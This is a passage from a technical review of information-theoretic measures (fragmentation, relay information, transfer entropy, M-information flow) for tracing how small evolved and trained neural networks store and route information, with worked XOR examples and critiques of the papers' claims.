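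| c | Eight-step delay (two nodes) | Three nodes that each depend on two others jointly |
| d | Five-step delay (three nodes) | One node that depends on two jointly, and three that depend on three |

In brain c, memory nodes 2 and 7 together determine the eight-step output, but neither alone has any mutual information with it. The table below traces four successive bits, p, q, r and s, from when they appear at node 6. At each step, node 2 copies the previous value of node 6, node 7 stores the XOR of the previous values of nodes 2 and 6, and the output is the XOR of the previous values of nodes 2 and 7.

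| Step | Node 6 | Node 2 | Node 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | | | |
| 2 | q | p | | |
| 3 | r | q | p XOR q | |
| 4 | s | r | q XOR r | q XOR (p XOR q) = p |

At step 3, none of these nodes reveals p on its own. Node 7 holds p in encrypted form, and node 2 holds the key, q. At step 4, the output gate combines them and recovers p. Venkatesh and colleagues' network, discussed in the first section, hides a message with a random bit in the same way, but here the key is the next bit of the input. Someone who measured one node at a time would see the information disappear and return, although the brain has only delayed it. Plain copying could replace the XOR gates on this route without changing the answer. Bohm and colleagues say that such cycles of encryption and decryption are not rare in their results.

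To trace these routes, they made a second matrix for each brain, in which the inputs and memory nodes at one time step predict the memory nodes and outputs at the next. For every predicted node, they looked for the distinct sets that predict it perfectly and drew an arrow to it from each member of those sets. In the resulting flow graph, each arrow is labeled with the share of the target's entropy that its source accounts for alone. In brain c, the arrows from nodes 2 and 7 to the output are both labeled 0, even though the output depends on both nodes.

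The flow graph can show encryption that does not appear in the matrix for the outputs. In brain b, a single memory node predicts each output at the last step, but some of the information first passes through an encrypted cycle.

### The same wiring, used differently over time

In their second experiment, Bohm and colleagues made the block-catching game harder. Blocks were now two, three or four units wide. The agent had to catch the smallest blocks, avoid the largest, and catch medium blocks only if they were moving right. The three widths, 20 starting positions and two directions gave 120 test conditions. The researchers examined three Markov Brains that played perfectly, analyzing each over all 31 time steps and again over only the last quarter.

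Bohm and colleagues expected that, by the last quarter, the memory nodes would hold all the information the agent needed about the block. But even all eight memory nodes together did not perfectly predict many of the features, although the agents never made a wrong decision. The researchers suggest that an agent might decide early, move to the right place and then lose the information about the block. It might also store information outside its brain, since its position affects what its sensors detect next. R would not count information that returns through the sensors in this way.

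Where these brains compute their output depends on which part of the game we measure. Over the full game, the simplest of the three brains used all four sensors and two memory nodes. In the last quarter, none of the sensors influenced the motors in the flow graph, and one memory node that held the direction of movement set both motors. Three of the sensors were never on during this time, so their entropy was zero. The fourth was on only for medium blocks moving right, one of the six kinds of block, so its entropy was 0.65 bits. If we had only the last quarter of the recording, we might conclude that the agent doesn't need its sensors. In the most complex brain, some information took as many as five time steps to get from sensors to motors over the full game, but in the last quarter it passed through at most one internal node.

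The flow graphs also left some routes uncertain. In the most complex brain, two sets of nodes each predicted one memory node perfectly. The sets shared two nodes, but one also contained a sensor and the other a further memory node. The wiring allowed either route, so it did not show which one the brain used. More data would not help, because the 120 conditions cover every possible game. To decide between the routes, an experimenter would have to force the nodes into combinations of values that never occur during normal play.

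### Do complicated routes make a brain fragile?

Since simple and complicated brains can score equally well, selection for a high score does not directly favour the simple ones. Bohm and colleagues tested whether complexity has a hidden disadvantage. For every perfect block-catching brain, they created 100 mutants and divided the mutants' average score by the original's. They compared this ratio with the number of arrows in the brain's flow graph for the full game.

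Brains with more arrows lost more of their score when mutated. For Markov Brains, this might be because complicated brains have more gates, and therefore more genes for mutations to damage. But Bohm and colleagues found the same trend in recurrent networks, which all have the same number of weights.

They suspect that fragmented and encrypted information is more fragile, but the number of arrows is a crude measure of fragmentation or encryption. A brain that passes bits along a longer chain of nodes has more arrows even if it encrypts nothing. The count also includes arrows from alternative sets, some of which may not correspond to real routes.

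Spreading information over many nodes can make a network robust or fragile, depending on how the information is spread. In Gutknecht and colleagues' digit networks, described in the previous section, information was spread as redundant copies, so losing a neuron did almost no harm. Encryption makes a network fragile, because losing either the key or the encrypted bit makes the message unreadable. Smearing does not distinguish redundant copies from separate pieces of information, and the number of arrows does not distinguish encryption from longer routes, so neither measure reliably predicts how a network will respond to damage.

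### From eight nodes to thousands

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional node. Eight nodes have 255 sets, the 20 hidden neurons of Hintze and Adami's digit network have 1,048,575, and 100 nodes have about 10³⁰. Bohm and colleagues save time by starting with the smallest sets and stopping as soon as one reaches the threshold. This works well if a few nodes hold the feature. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a computer can check all 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, but there are over 8 trillion sets of five.

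Even with unlimited computing power, the sample size would limit how much fragmentation could be measured. If 30 neurons switch on and off independently and each is on half the time, they will almost certainly have a different pattern for each of 10,000 images, so those patterns predict every label in the sample perfectly. The measured fragmentation could therefore never be much higher than 30, even if the network spread the information across many more neurons.

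The method also needs discrete values, and binarising can change the result. Suppose one neuron takes the values −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four combinations of a block's size and direction. With exact values, the fragmentation of the combination is 1. After binarising, the neuron encodes only the size or only the direction, so the analysis would find that more nodes are necessary or that no set of nodes is sufficient.

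Bohm and colleagues avoided this problem in their recurrent networks by making the memory itself binary. After each step, negative memory values became 0 and positive ones became 1 before they returned as inputs, so the analysis used the same values as the network. Earlier work had indicated that recurrent networks of this kind play the block-catching game better with binary than with continuous memory. But a network trained with continuous values may depend on the differences that binarising removes.

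In their later work on trained digit networks, Hintze and Adami replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy one, which looks for a small informative set without trying every combination. They also searched for sets that relay information from the input to the output, instead of sets that predict a feature.

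## Which neurons relay information from input to output?

Neurons that predict a feature may not pass it on, so Hintze and Adami introduced relay information. It is meant to measure how much of the information passing from input to output goes through a chosen set of hidden neurons and not through the rest of the layer. They developed it on the digit network from the first section, which has a single layer of 20 hidden neurons.

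### Splitting the layer in two

Let L be the numeral in the image and O the network's answer. An analyst splits the hidden neurons into a relay set Y_R and an excluded set Y₀. Relay information is the three-way mutual information between L, O and Y_R, given Y₀:

$$I_R = I(L;O;Y_R\,|\,Y_0) = I(L;O\,|\,Y_0) - I(L;O\,|\,Y_R,Y_0)$$

The first term is the information the answer provides about the numeral when the states of the excluded neurons are already known. The second is the information it still provides when the states of the relay neurons are known too.

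Hintze and Adami condition on the excluded neurons to guard against false positives. An inert neuron, which takes no part in the calculation, might happen to copy the state of a neuron that relays information. They consider this unlikely in their network but more likely in recurrent networks and brains.

The particular relay information is a separate value for each numeral. For the numeral 7, L is whether the image is a 7, and O is whether the network answers 7. If all ten numerals are equally common, this value is at most 0.469 bits.

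### What the formula reduces to

In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons fully determine the answer. Once we know all of them, the answer reveals nothing more about the numeral, so the second term is zero:

$$I_R = I(L;O\,|\,Y_0)$$

The relay neurons no longer appear in the formula. Their relay information is the mutual information between the numeral and the answer given the excluded neurons, so it depends on what information the excluded neurons lack.

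If the network is always right, O equals L, and the formula becomes even simpler:

$$I_R = H(L\,|\,Y_0)$$

The measure now doesn't include the system's answer either, so it doesn't depend on the neurons' outgoing weights. Suppose one neuron carries a 1-bit label to the output, while a second neuron has the same value but outgoing weights of zero. Each neuron has a relay information of 0 when the other is in the excluded set, and the two together have 1 bit. The measure therefore can't be used to identify which neuron relays the label. Conditioning on the excluded neurons, which was meant to remove the second neuron's contribution, also removes the first's.

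A network that makes mistakes stays close to this simple case. In general, I_R equals H(L|Y₀) − H(L|O,Y₀), and the subtracted term cannot exceed the uncertainty about the numeral that remains once the answer is known. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain a value can be when we can guess it with a given error rate. At 96% accuracy, the limit is 0.37 bits.

### Two values per neuron

Relay information would be useless if it were computed from exact activations. A tanh neuron's exact value usually identifies the image, so any single neuron left out of the relay set would be enough to determine the numeral, and every set smaller than the whole layer would score zero.

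Hintze and Adami avoid this by reducing each neuron's activations to two values. In earlier work, they split the activations at the median, which puts half of the images in each bin and so always gives the neuron 1 bit of entropy. They now use k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into two groups of similar values that can differ in size.

The choice of binning method can greatly change the measured information. Suppose a tenth of the images are 7s, and a neuron is a perfect detector of them, strongly active for every 7 and inactive for every other image. K-means puts the 7s in one bin and the rest in the other, and the measured information about whether an image is a 7 is 0.469 bits. A median split puts half the images in each bin, so the 7s share a bin with other images that make up four tenths of the total, and the measured information drops to 0.108 bits.

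The two-valued patterns may no longer determine the answer completely, so the second term of the definition can be above zero. Y_R and Y₀ together always contain the same 20 neurons, so this term is the same for every split and does not affect comparisons between relay sets.

### Removing one neuron at a time

To avoid testing all 2²⁰ − 1 possible relay sets, Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm, one that makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

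1. Put all the neurons in the relay set.
2. For each neuron in the relay set, calculate the relay information that would remain if that neuron moved to the excluded set.
3. Move the neuron whose removal leaves the most relay information, and record the loss.
4. Repeat until the relay set is empty.

The greedy search takes N(N+1)/2 calculations for N neurons, or 210 for the digit network. On a desktop computer, it took about 30 seconds for all ten numerals, while the exhaustive search took about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy search would also take about a day for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

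The loss recorded when the algorithm removes neuron n is

$$\Delta I(n) = I_R(Y_R \cup n) - I_R(Y_R)$$

The loss when a neuron is removed is a poor measure of its importance, because the neuron may appear to contribute nothing if the algorithm has already removed another neuron it depends on. Hintze and Adami therefore measure a neuron's importance by its aggregated relay information, which is the sum of all the losses up to and including its own removal. A neuron's essentiality is the loss when it is the first one removed from the full set.

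The aggregated score has a built-in bias toward the neurons the algorithm keeps longest. The losses add up to the full layer's relay information minus what remains, so the last neuron removed always receives the full amount, regardless of what it does.

### Why copies make the answer ambiguous

The scores can depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the network is always right. One hidden neuron holds a, two hold b, and the fourth holds random noise. The algorithm removes the noise neuron first, which loses no information. Removing any one of the other three would then leave 1 bit, so the three tie.

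| Step | Removed if the tie goes to b | Bits left | Aggregated score | Removed if the tie goes to a | Bits left | Aggregated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | 2 | 0 | Noise | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | First copy of b | 1 | 1 | a | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Second copy of b | 1 | 1 | First copy of b | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | a | 0 | 2 | Second copy of b | 0 | 2 |

Neuron a is the most important in the first case, but both copies of b outrank it in the second. The second ranking also fails to identify the best single-neuron set, since a alone has 1 bit of relay information and a copy of b alone has none.

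Hintze and Adami recognise this problem. In their example, three neurons in a layer of ten might jointly relay the information, while another two hold all of the same information. The pair is the smallest set that holds everything, but the algorithm may break up the pair and end with the three. If two sets were equally small, there would be no single right answer.

One remedy is to follow every branch whenever there is a tie. Hintze and Adami did not try this, because it takes much longer and they did not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. That expectation is doubtful for networks trained with dropout, which silences random neurons during training. According to *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, dropout increases redundancy and makes networks much less sensitive to damage. Gutknecht and colleagues' experiments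 with silenced neurons, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

### Can a smaller set relay more than a larger one?

Hintze and Adami justify the greedy search by claiming that a set of neurons can never have more information than a larger set that contains it. This is true of ordinary mutual information, because ignoring a neuron can't tell us more about the output. Their proof, which concerns that quantity, shows that removing several neurons at once loses at least as much information as removing only the one among them whose removal loses the least, as long as nothing is stored redundantly.

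The claim is false for relay information. A counterexample uses two independent fair bits, A and B. The label is A, one hidden neuron holds A, the other holds B, and the output is A XOR B.

- For the full set, nothing is excluded. The output by itself says nothing about A, so the relay information is I(A; A XOR B) = 0 bits.
- For neuron A alone, B is excluded. Someone who knows B can work out A from the output, so the relay information is I(A; A XOR B | B) = 1 bit.

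The smaller set has more relay information than the larger one. Excluding a neuron can raise the score because the three-way mutual information can be negative, as in the XOR example in the section on redundancy.

The network in this example is right only half the time. If a network is always right, the claim holds, because relay information is then H(L|Y₀), and learning the value of another excluded neuron can never increase that uncertainty on average. The claim also holds if the network makes the same mistake every time it sees a given numeral, because the answer then depends only on the numeral. In all other cases, a subset's relay information can exceed that of a larger set by at most H(L|O), the uncertainty about the numeral that remains once the answer is known. For the digit network this is again 0.37 bits, so the error in the claim probably matters little there. It could matter more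 in a network with poor accuracy, for example early in training.

Even when the claim holds and there are no ties, the greedy search can go wrong. Suppose one neuron holds 0.4 bits about the label and two identical neurons hold a separate 0.5 bits, again in a network that is always right. The algorithm first excludes the neuron with 0.4 bits and then one of the identical pair, for a total loss of 0.9 bits, whereas excluding the identical pair would lose only 0.5 bits.

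### What does essentiality measure?

Hintze and Adami write that a redundant neuron has zero essentiality. They also describe encrypted sets, in which removing any one neuron leaves the others with no information. Neither statement follows from their definition of relay information.

By that definition, removing a neuron n from the full set lowers the measure by I(L;O) − I(L;O|n), which is the three-way mutual information between the label, the answer and that neuron. The other hidden neurons do not affect this quantity. In a network that is always right, a neuron's essentiality equals the mutual information between that neuron and the label.

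The table compares this with the loss we get by measuring how much information the remaining neuron holds by itself, without conditioning on the one removed. Both networks have two hidden neurons and always predict the 1-bit label correctly.

| Hidden neurons | Loss when one is removed, by the definition (bits) | Loss without conditioning on the removed neuron (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the label | 1 | 0 |
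| A random key, and the label encrypted with it | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the paper's descriptions and what we would expect "essential" to mean. The definition gives the opposite result in both cases.

It is unclear from the printed pseudocode which version produced the results. The pseudocode conditions on the neurons excluded before the current step but not on the neuron being tested, so its first step gives the values in the last column. However, it then removes the neuron whose removal leaves the least information, while according to the text the procedure should keep as much information as possible.

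Even the last column would describe only single neurons. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) includes an artificial system of 24 components with three redundant pairs. Disabling one member of a pair has little effect, but disabling both destroys the module. Hintze and Adami caution that essentiality can be wrong for a neuron that matters only after another is removed.

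### A network with known relays

To test the method, Hintze and Adami built a control network in which they knew what each neuron did. They first trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, to distinguish one numeral from the other nine. They then combined the ten, without further training, into one network with 20 hidden neurons, where each output neuron received signals only from its own pair.

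The small networks reached 98% accuracy, although a detector that always outputs "no" would reach about 90%. The ordinary network, trained on all the numerals at once, reached 96% after 43 passes through the data.

In the composite network, aggregated relay information identified the right pair of neurons for each numeral, apart from some noise, and these neurons also had high essentiality. One neuron scored high for the numeral 1 but had no essentiality. This can happen because the aggregated score is cumulative, so if the algorithm happens to remove a neuron late, that neuron's score includes the losses from earlier removals.

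The ordinary network had no such pairs. Many neurons had high scores for several numerals, in no apparent order, which fits the smearing that Hintze and colleagues found in their evolved recurrent networks. Neurons with high aggregated scores often had low essentiality, so Hintze and Adami conclude that many neurons hold redundant information. That follows if they calculated the loss without conditioning on the removed neuron. If they used the definition as written, low essentiality means that a neuron carries little information about a numeral by itself, and the information could be spread across neurons without redundancy.

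The paper also compares the greedy search with an exhaustive search of every relay set. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets had more information than the one the algorithm chose. This is a good result for 210 calculations, but it is weaker than the paper's claim that the algorithm finds the minimal informative set in almost all cases. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten neurons from 20, so up to about 1,660 sets of ten could have more information than the chosen one. This matters if we want to know exactly which neurons are in the best set.

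### Does relay information predict damage?

Hintze and Adami then disabled sets of hidden neurons by setting their activations to zero and measured the effect on each numeral. Larger sets tend to have more relay information, and disabling them tends to do more damage, so the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted the damage from both relay information and set size.

| Network | Share of the variation in damage explained (r²) |
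|---|---|
| Composite | Above 0.75 for every numeral |
| Ordinary | Above 0.45 for every numeral |

Relay information had more influence than set size in both networks. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker result in the ordinary network to information being spread over more neurons. They credit relay information with the explained variation, but the regression also included set size, which may account for some of that variation. The very large F-value they report (above 150,000) adds little evidence, since the sets are all combinations of the same 20 neurons and overlap heavily.

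The simplified formula explains why relay information should be connected to the effect of disabling the relay neurons. Once these neurons are fixed at zero, the answer can depend only on the excluded neurons, so it cannot contain more information about the numeral than they do. If the network was always right before, disabling the relay set must remove at least H(L|Y₀) bits, the set's relay information, from the answer.

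This guarantee works in only one direction. If the excluded neurons hold the numeral, the relay information is zero, but the network may still fail because its output weights cannot read the numeral from those neurons alone. The guarantee also assumes exact activations. Reducing a neuron's activation to two values can hide information that the output layer still receives, so the network may not need a set of neurons with high measured relay information.

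### Are 60,000 images enough?

The entropy estimate from the 60,000 training images cannot exceed 15.87 bits, but 20 two-valued neurons have 2²⁰ possible patterns, so their entropy can be as high as 20 bits. If the layer used all patterns equally often, only about one image in 18 would share its pattern with another. The bias of the entropy estimate would then be 12.6 bits, according to a standard approximation.

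Too few samples would make relay information look too low. If nearly every image has its own pattern in the excluded neurons, those neurons appear to identify the numeral, and the relay set appears to contribute nothing. The error would be largest for small relay sets, because they leave the most neurons excluded. The exhaustive search could not reveal this error, because it used the same estimates as the greedy search.

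Hintze and Adami argue that the problem does not arise, because the output has only about 3.32 bits of entropy and training should bring the hidden layer's entropy close to that value. This does not follow from the theory, because many hidden patterns can lead to the same answer. Several networks in the section on measured entropy kept nearly all the differences between images in their hidden layers.

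Hintze and Adami's measurement is better evidence. They report a hidden-layer entropy of 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns, which 60,000 images would be more than enough to sample. This is surprisingly low, because it means the 20 neurons hardly ever respond differently to two images of the same numeral, even though people write numerals in many ways and the network misreads about 4% of them. Hintze and Adami also found that the exact activations form about ten clusters, one for each numeral. This supports the view that images of the same numeral produce similar responses, but a cluster can still contain many two-valued patterns if its members fall on both sides of a neuron's threshold.

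The low figure, if correct, also conflicts with Hintze and Adami's reason for not following tied branches, which was that they expected redundant sets to be uncommon. Nine well-chosen neurons are always enough to tell ten patterns apart, so at least 11 of the 20 would add nothing to the rest, and redundant sets would be common in this network.

Sampling would be much harder in a layer of 1,000 neurons. The greedy search might finish in a day, but it could reliably measure only the first relay sets it tested, unless the neurons again used only a few patterns.

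### Follow-up studies and deeper networks

In the closest follow-up, *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) used relay information to test whether networks with separate modules are harder to fool. They trained 100 digit networks, each with only one hidden layer of 20 neurons, at each of several dropout rates. They then shifted every pixel of the test images slightly in the direction that increased the network's error.

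Dropout made the networks slightly harder to fool, but only at rates of about 3.5% to 5%. Higher rates made them easier to fool. Dropout also increased smearing over a wide range of rates. Sardar and colleagues calculated smearing from each neuron's aggregated relay information for each numeral. Less smeared networks were more robust, but this correlation combines networks trained at all the dropout rates, so it may arise partly because high rates increase smearing and separately reduce robustness.

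Sardar and colleagues also used the curvature of the error to estimate how much each weight matters for each numeral. How much the numerals relied on the same weights correlated only weakly with smearing (0.08), so whether a network looks modular depends on whether we examine its weights or its neurons' relay information. Sardar and colleagues left more complex data and networks to future work.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) examined deeper networks, with three hidden layers, that had learned five related calculations on binary sequences. It mapped their functions by silencing one weight at a time and measuring the change in each output. Weights in earlier layers tended to support several calculations, while those in later layers more often supported only one. The study did not use relay information, so its result does not test that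 measure.

In principle, relay information can be calculated for each layer of a deep network in turn, using the same simplified formula, as long as everything that reaches the output passes through that layer. But many networks, including most language models, have connections that skip layers, so some information about the input can bypass the neurons under study. The answer then still provides information about the label even when the states of all those neurons are known. As a result, the second term of the definition is above zero, and the layer's relay information is less than the mutual information between label and answer.

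## Can information be followed along connections?

Relay information is computed from a single snapshot of a hidden layer between input and output. *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (2025) notes that researchers had demonstrated the method only on networks without recurrence. In a recurrent network, nodes feed back into each other over many time steps, so it also matters which node sends information to which, and when.

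### Transfer entropy

The mutual information between one node's state and another node's state a step later can be high even if the two nodes aren't connected. Suppose two unconnected neurons switch on and off together, changing at every time step, and a recording is equally likely to start with both on or both off. Either neuron's state perfectly predicts the other's next state, so the mutual information is 1 bit, although neither neuron affects the other.

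Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to separate information that two processes exchange from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. Transfer entropy is the amount that a source's past adds to the prediction of a target, beyond what the target's own past provides:

$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}|Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}|Y_t,X_t)$$

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that transfer entropy, despite its name, is a conditional mutual information, I(Y_{t+1};X_t|Y_t). This version uses one time step of history, and longer histories can give different results. For the blinking neurons it is zero, because each neuron's own state determines its next one. If X is a new random bit at every step and Y copies it one step later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from X to Y and zero from Y to X.

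Transfer entropy measures prediction, so it can miss a real influence. Even if one of the blinking neurons copied the other, the transfer entropy would be zero, because the copying neuron's own past would predict its next state just as well. Transfer entropy can also indicate an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose a random signal reaches X after one step and Y after two, by way of a third node. X then predicts Y's next state, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit even though they aren't connected.

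### Sources that act together

A different problem arises when two sources determine the target jointly. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) calculates the transfer entropy for all 16 logic gates with two inputs, X and Y, assuming that the inputs are independent fair bits and that the output Z doesn't depend on its own past.

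| Gate | Entropy of Z (bits) | Transfer from X | Transfer from Y | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND, OR and six similar gates | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR and its negation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For XOR, transfer entropy misses all the information, because all of it is synergistic.

Transfer entropy can assign information to the wrong place when there is feedback. If a node's next state is the XOR of its current state Z and an input Y, the transfer entropy from Y to Z is 1 bit, while Z's current state by itself has no information about its next one. The whole bit is attributed to Y, although the next state depends equally on Y and Z. In *Information Flows?* (2015), James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue that transfer entropy therefore does not measure information flow, because it attributes to one source an influence that cannot be localised to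 that source.

One remedy is to condition on the other sources too. Lizier and colleagues call the result conditional transfer entropy and the ordinary version apparent transfer entropy. Each input of an XOR gate then scores 1 bit. But the inputs of an AND gate score 0.5 bits each, which adds up to more than the output's 0.81 bits. Two identical sources both score zero. The results depend on the choice of conditioning nodes, as they did for the three-bit program in the first section.

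### A test on circuits with known wiring

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also tested how much these errors matter in circuits evolved to do a task. They used Markov Brains with 16 on-off neurons and only two-input gates, so they could work out which neurons really influence which.

In the motion detection task, two neighbouring sensors each received a signal or no signal at two successive time steps. The circuit had to classify the 16 possible patterns as movement in one direction, movement in the other, or no movement. In the sound localisation task, a sound reached two "ears" with a varying delay, and the circuit had to identify which of five angles it came from. For each task, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations.

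They first disabled each gate in turn to find the essential ones, and added up the errors these gates should cause according to the table above. They then recorded every neuron on all possible trials, calculated the transfer entropy for every pair, and counted any value above zero as a detected influence.

| Average per perfect circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of perfect circuits | 98 | 71 |
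| Essential gates | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Bits correctly attributed, in theory | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Bits in error, in theory | 1.33 | 2.39 |
| Real influences detected in recordings | 13.1 (69.8%) | 21.5 (80.9%) |
| False alarms in recordings | 15.2 (6.4%) | 34.4 (15.0%) |

More than half of the detected influences were false, 54% in motion detection and 62% in sound localisation. The false-alarm rates look low only because most pairs of neurons have no influence on each other. These circuits had about 19 and 27 real influences among 256 possible pairs (counting each neuron's influence on itself). Some of these false influences ran opposite to the wiring, which can happen when a periodic signal creates accidental correlations. Raising the threshold above zero removes false alarms but also loses real influences.

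Tehrani-Saleh and Adami describe the theoretical errors as lower bounds because these leave out problems such as feedback and limited data. But the errors are calculated assuming that every gate receives independent fair bits, which can make them too large. If one input of an XOR gate is on 90% of the time, the transfer entropy from the other input is 0.53 bits, not zero.

The theoretical errors also poorly predicted which influences transfer entropy would detect in the recordings. In theory, transfer entropy gets a larger share of the bits wrong in sound localisation than in motion detection (38% versus 29%), yet it detected more of the real influences in sound localisation. This can happen because an influence counts as detected even if transfer entropy greatly underestimates its size. For example, an AND gate adds to the theoretical error, but both of its inputs still have a transfer entropy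 above zero.

These conditions were close to ideal, since the neurons had no noise, the recordings covered all of them, and each state depended only on the step before. Even so, testing every possible input did not produce every possible combination of neuron states. In an artificial network, knowing the wiring helps because we can ignore any apparent transfer between unconnected nodes. Lizier and colleagues accept a node as a source only if it directly feeds the target. This removes the backward flows but does not recover the influences that transfer entropy missed.

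### Evolution compared with backpropagation

Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, asked whether the training method affects how information moves through a recurrent network. They trained 50 networks by mutation and selection and 50 by gradient descent, using backpropagation to calculate the gradients. The task was to classify blocks that were small or large, bright or dark, and on the left or right. Each network had four sensors, 16 recurrent nodes and eight outputs, one for each kind of block. A block appeared for two of four time steps, early, in the middle or late, so the network had to remember it. All 100 networks learned to classify the blocks perfectly.

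Hintze and Adami split each node's values at the median and measured the transfer entropy from sets of 1 to 15 nodes to one other node. Their earlier study of single source nodes had found no difference between evolved networks and networks trained by backpropagation. But as the sets grew, the transferred information increased more in the evolved networks. Transfer per source node was highest in sets of three nodes in the evolved networks and in sets of two in the networks trained by backpropagation. The two kinds of network had similar distributions of weights, although the evolved ones had more weights at zero.

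Hintze and Adami call the transfer in evolved networks more focused because each source node transfers more information. But the set size at which transfer per source node peaks depends partly on their method. A two-valued target has at most 1 bit of entropy, so transfer per source node must eventually fall as the set of source nodes grows. The 24 test cases also contain only 96 moments, and seven two-valued nodes can give each moment its own pattern. A set that identifies the moment predicts every node's next state, however little the network relies on the connections between them.

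The peaks also cast doubt on Hintze and Adami's suggestion that encryption plays no role in these networks and that larger sets protect information through redundancy. If sets of three transfer more per node than single nodes do, an average set of three transfers more than the sum of its members' separate contributions, which requires some synergy among the source nodes. This synergy need not be complete encryption, but redundancy alone would make the set transfer less than that sum.

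Transfer entropy is less useful in networks without memory. *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024) uses it to measure information transfer between layers. If the images arrive in random order and the network keeps nothing from one image to the next, a layer's response to the last image doesn't help predict its response to the current one. Transfer entropy then equals ordinary mutual information between the two layers and has the same problems with bins and the estimate ceiling.

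### Following one message

Transfer entropy also doesn't show what the transferred information is about. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a scheme for sending a number over a noisy line. Alice sends the number to Bob, who returns his estimate over a line without noise. Alice replies with the error, Bob corrects his estimate, and they repeat this until he is close to the number.

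Granger causality, an older measure related to transfer entropy, measures how much one time series improves the prediction of another. When Alice sends Bob a number and he sends back his estimates of it, Granger causality indicates a stronger influence from Bob to Alice, even though the number travels from Alice to Bob. This happens because Bob's estimates perfectly predict Alice's replies, while noise prevents her replies from perfectly predicting his estimates.

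Venkatesh and colleagues track information about only one variable, the message M. They unroll the system in time, so a node A becomes a series of nodes A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, one per time step. Every connection leads from a node at one step to a node at the next. A loop between A and B becomes a path such as A₀ → B₁ → A₂, and a node's memory becomes a connection from each copy of the node to the next. Each node can send a different value along each outgoing connection and add random values of its own. The message enters the system only at step 0.

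They require any definition of information flow to meet a condition they call the broken telephone property. If no connection carries information about the message M at some step, none may carry it later. Plain mutual information violates this condition in the network from the first section, which hides the message with a random bit. Node A starts with M, a fair bit, and node C generates an independent fair bit Z.

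| Step | Connection | Value | Information about M by itself (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A to its own memory | M | 1 |
| 0 | C to A | Z | 0 |
| 0 | C to its own memory | Z | 0 |
| 1 | A to B | M XOR Z | 0 |
| 1 | C to B | Z | 0 |
| 2 | B to the output | M | 1 |

The zeros at step 1, followed by 1 bit at step 2, violate the condition. But once Z is known, the connection from A to B carries 1 bit of information about M, which suggests using conditional mutual information.

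It is difficult to choose which other connections to condition on. Conditioning on one is not always enough. If a message M travels as M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, with the random bits Z₁ and Z₂ on separate connections, an observer needs both bits to decode it. Conditioning on all the other connections can also fail. If a node sends M XOR Z along two routes, each copy adds no information about M once the other copy is known.

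Venkatesh and colleagues' definition therefore allows any set of other connections. A connection E at step t carries M-information flow if at least one set S of the other connections at that step, possibly the empty set, satisfies

$$I\big(M;X(E)\,|\,X(S)\big) > 0$$

where X(E) is the value on the connection and X(S) the values on the set.

This definition meets their condition. If the connections at a given step are considered one at a time, the information they jointly contain about M is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it. If no connection carries M-information flow, every term in the sum is zero, so the values on the connections together contain no information about M. By the data processing inequality, nothing the system computes from those values can contain any either.

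### An unbroken path, and how to find it

The definition guarantees that if the values an output node sends have any mutual information with the message M, then at least one path leads to that node from the nodes where M entered, with M-information flow on every connection.

The proof is by contradiction. If no such path existed, we could divide the nodes into two groups, the first containing the inputs and the second containing the output node, so that no connection from the first to the second carries M-information flow. The earliest nodes in the second group would then receive no information about M. The same would be true of the nodes they send values to, and so on through time to the output, which contradicts the premise that the output has information about M.

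To find the paths, an algorithm searches backwards from the output:

1. Start at the output node and list the incoming connections that carry M-information flow.
2. Follow each of them back to the node that sent the value, and repeat the search there.
3. Mark an input node as valid on reaching it. Mark any other node as valid if at least one valid node sends it M-information flow, and as invalid otherwise.
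4. Keep the valid nodes and the connections with M-information flow between them.

The algorithm finds every such path, and the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. Venkatesh and colleagues apply it to the butterfly network, a standard example in communication theory. Two independent bits, M₁ and M₂, must both reach each of two receivers, and a shared link in the middle carries M₁ XOR M₂. One receiver gets M₁ over a separate link and combines it with the XOR to recover M₂. For this receiver, the algorithm finds two paths for M₁ but only one for M₂, through the shared link.

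### Orphans

In the network with the hidden message, Z also carries M-information flow at step 1, because anyone who knows M XOR Z can use Z to recover M. Yet node C receives nothing about M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan, meaning that at least one of its outgoing connections carries M-information flow but none of its incoming ones do.

Between steps 0 and 1, C only keeps Z in its memory. The stored value carries no M-information flow at step 0 and carries it at step 1 only because A has combined the message with a copy of Z. So M-information flow can begin at a place where nothing happens to the message.

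Orphans are unavoidable if we use only recorded values. M XOR Z and Z are both fair bits independent of M, and XORing them gives M. Their joint statistics don't show which is the encrypted message and which is the key, so a measure that assigns flow to one must assign it to the other. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because C by itself has no information about M.

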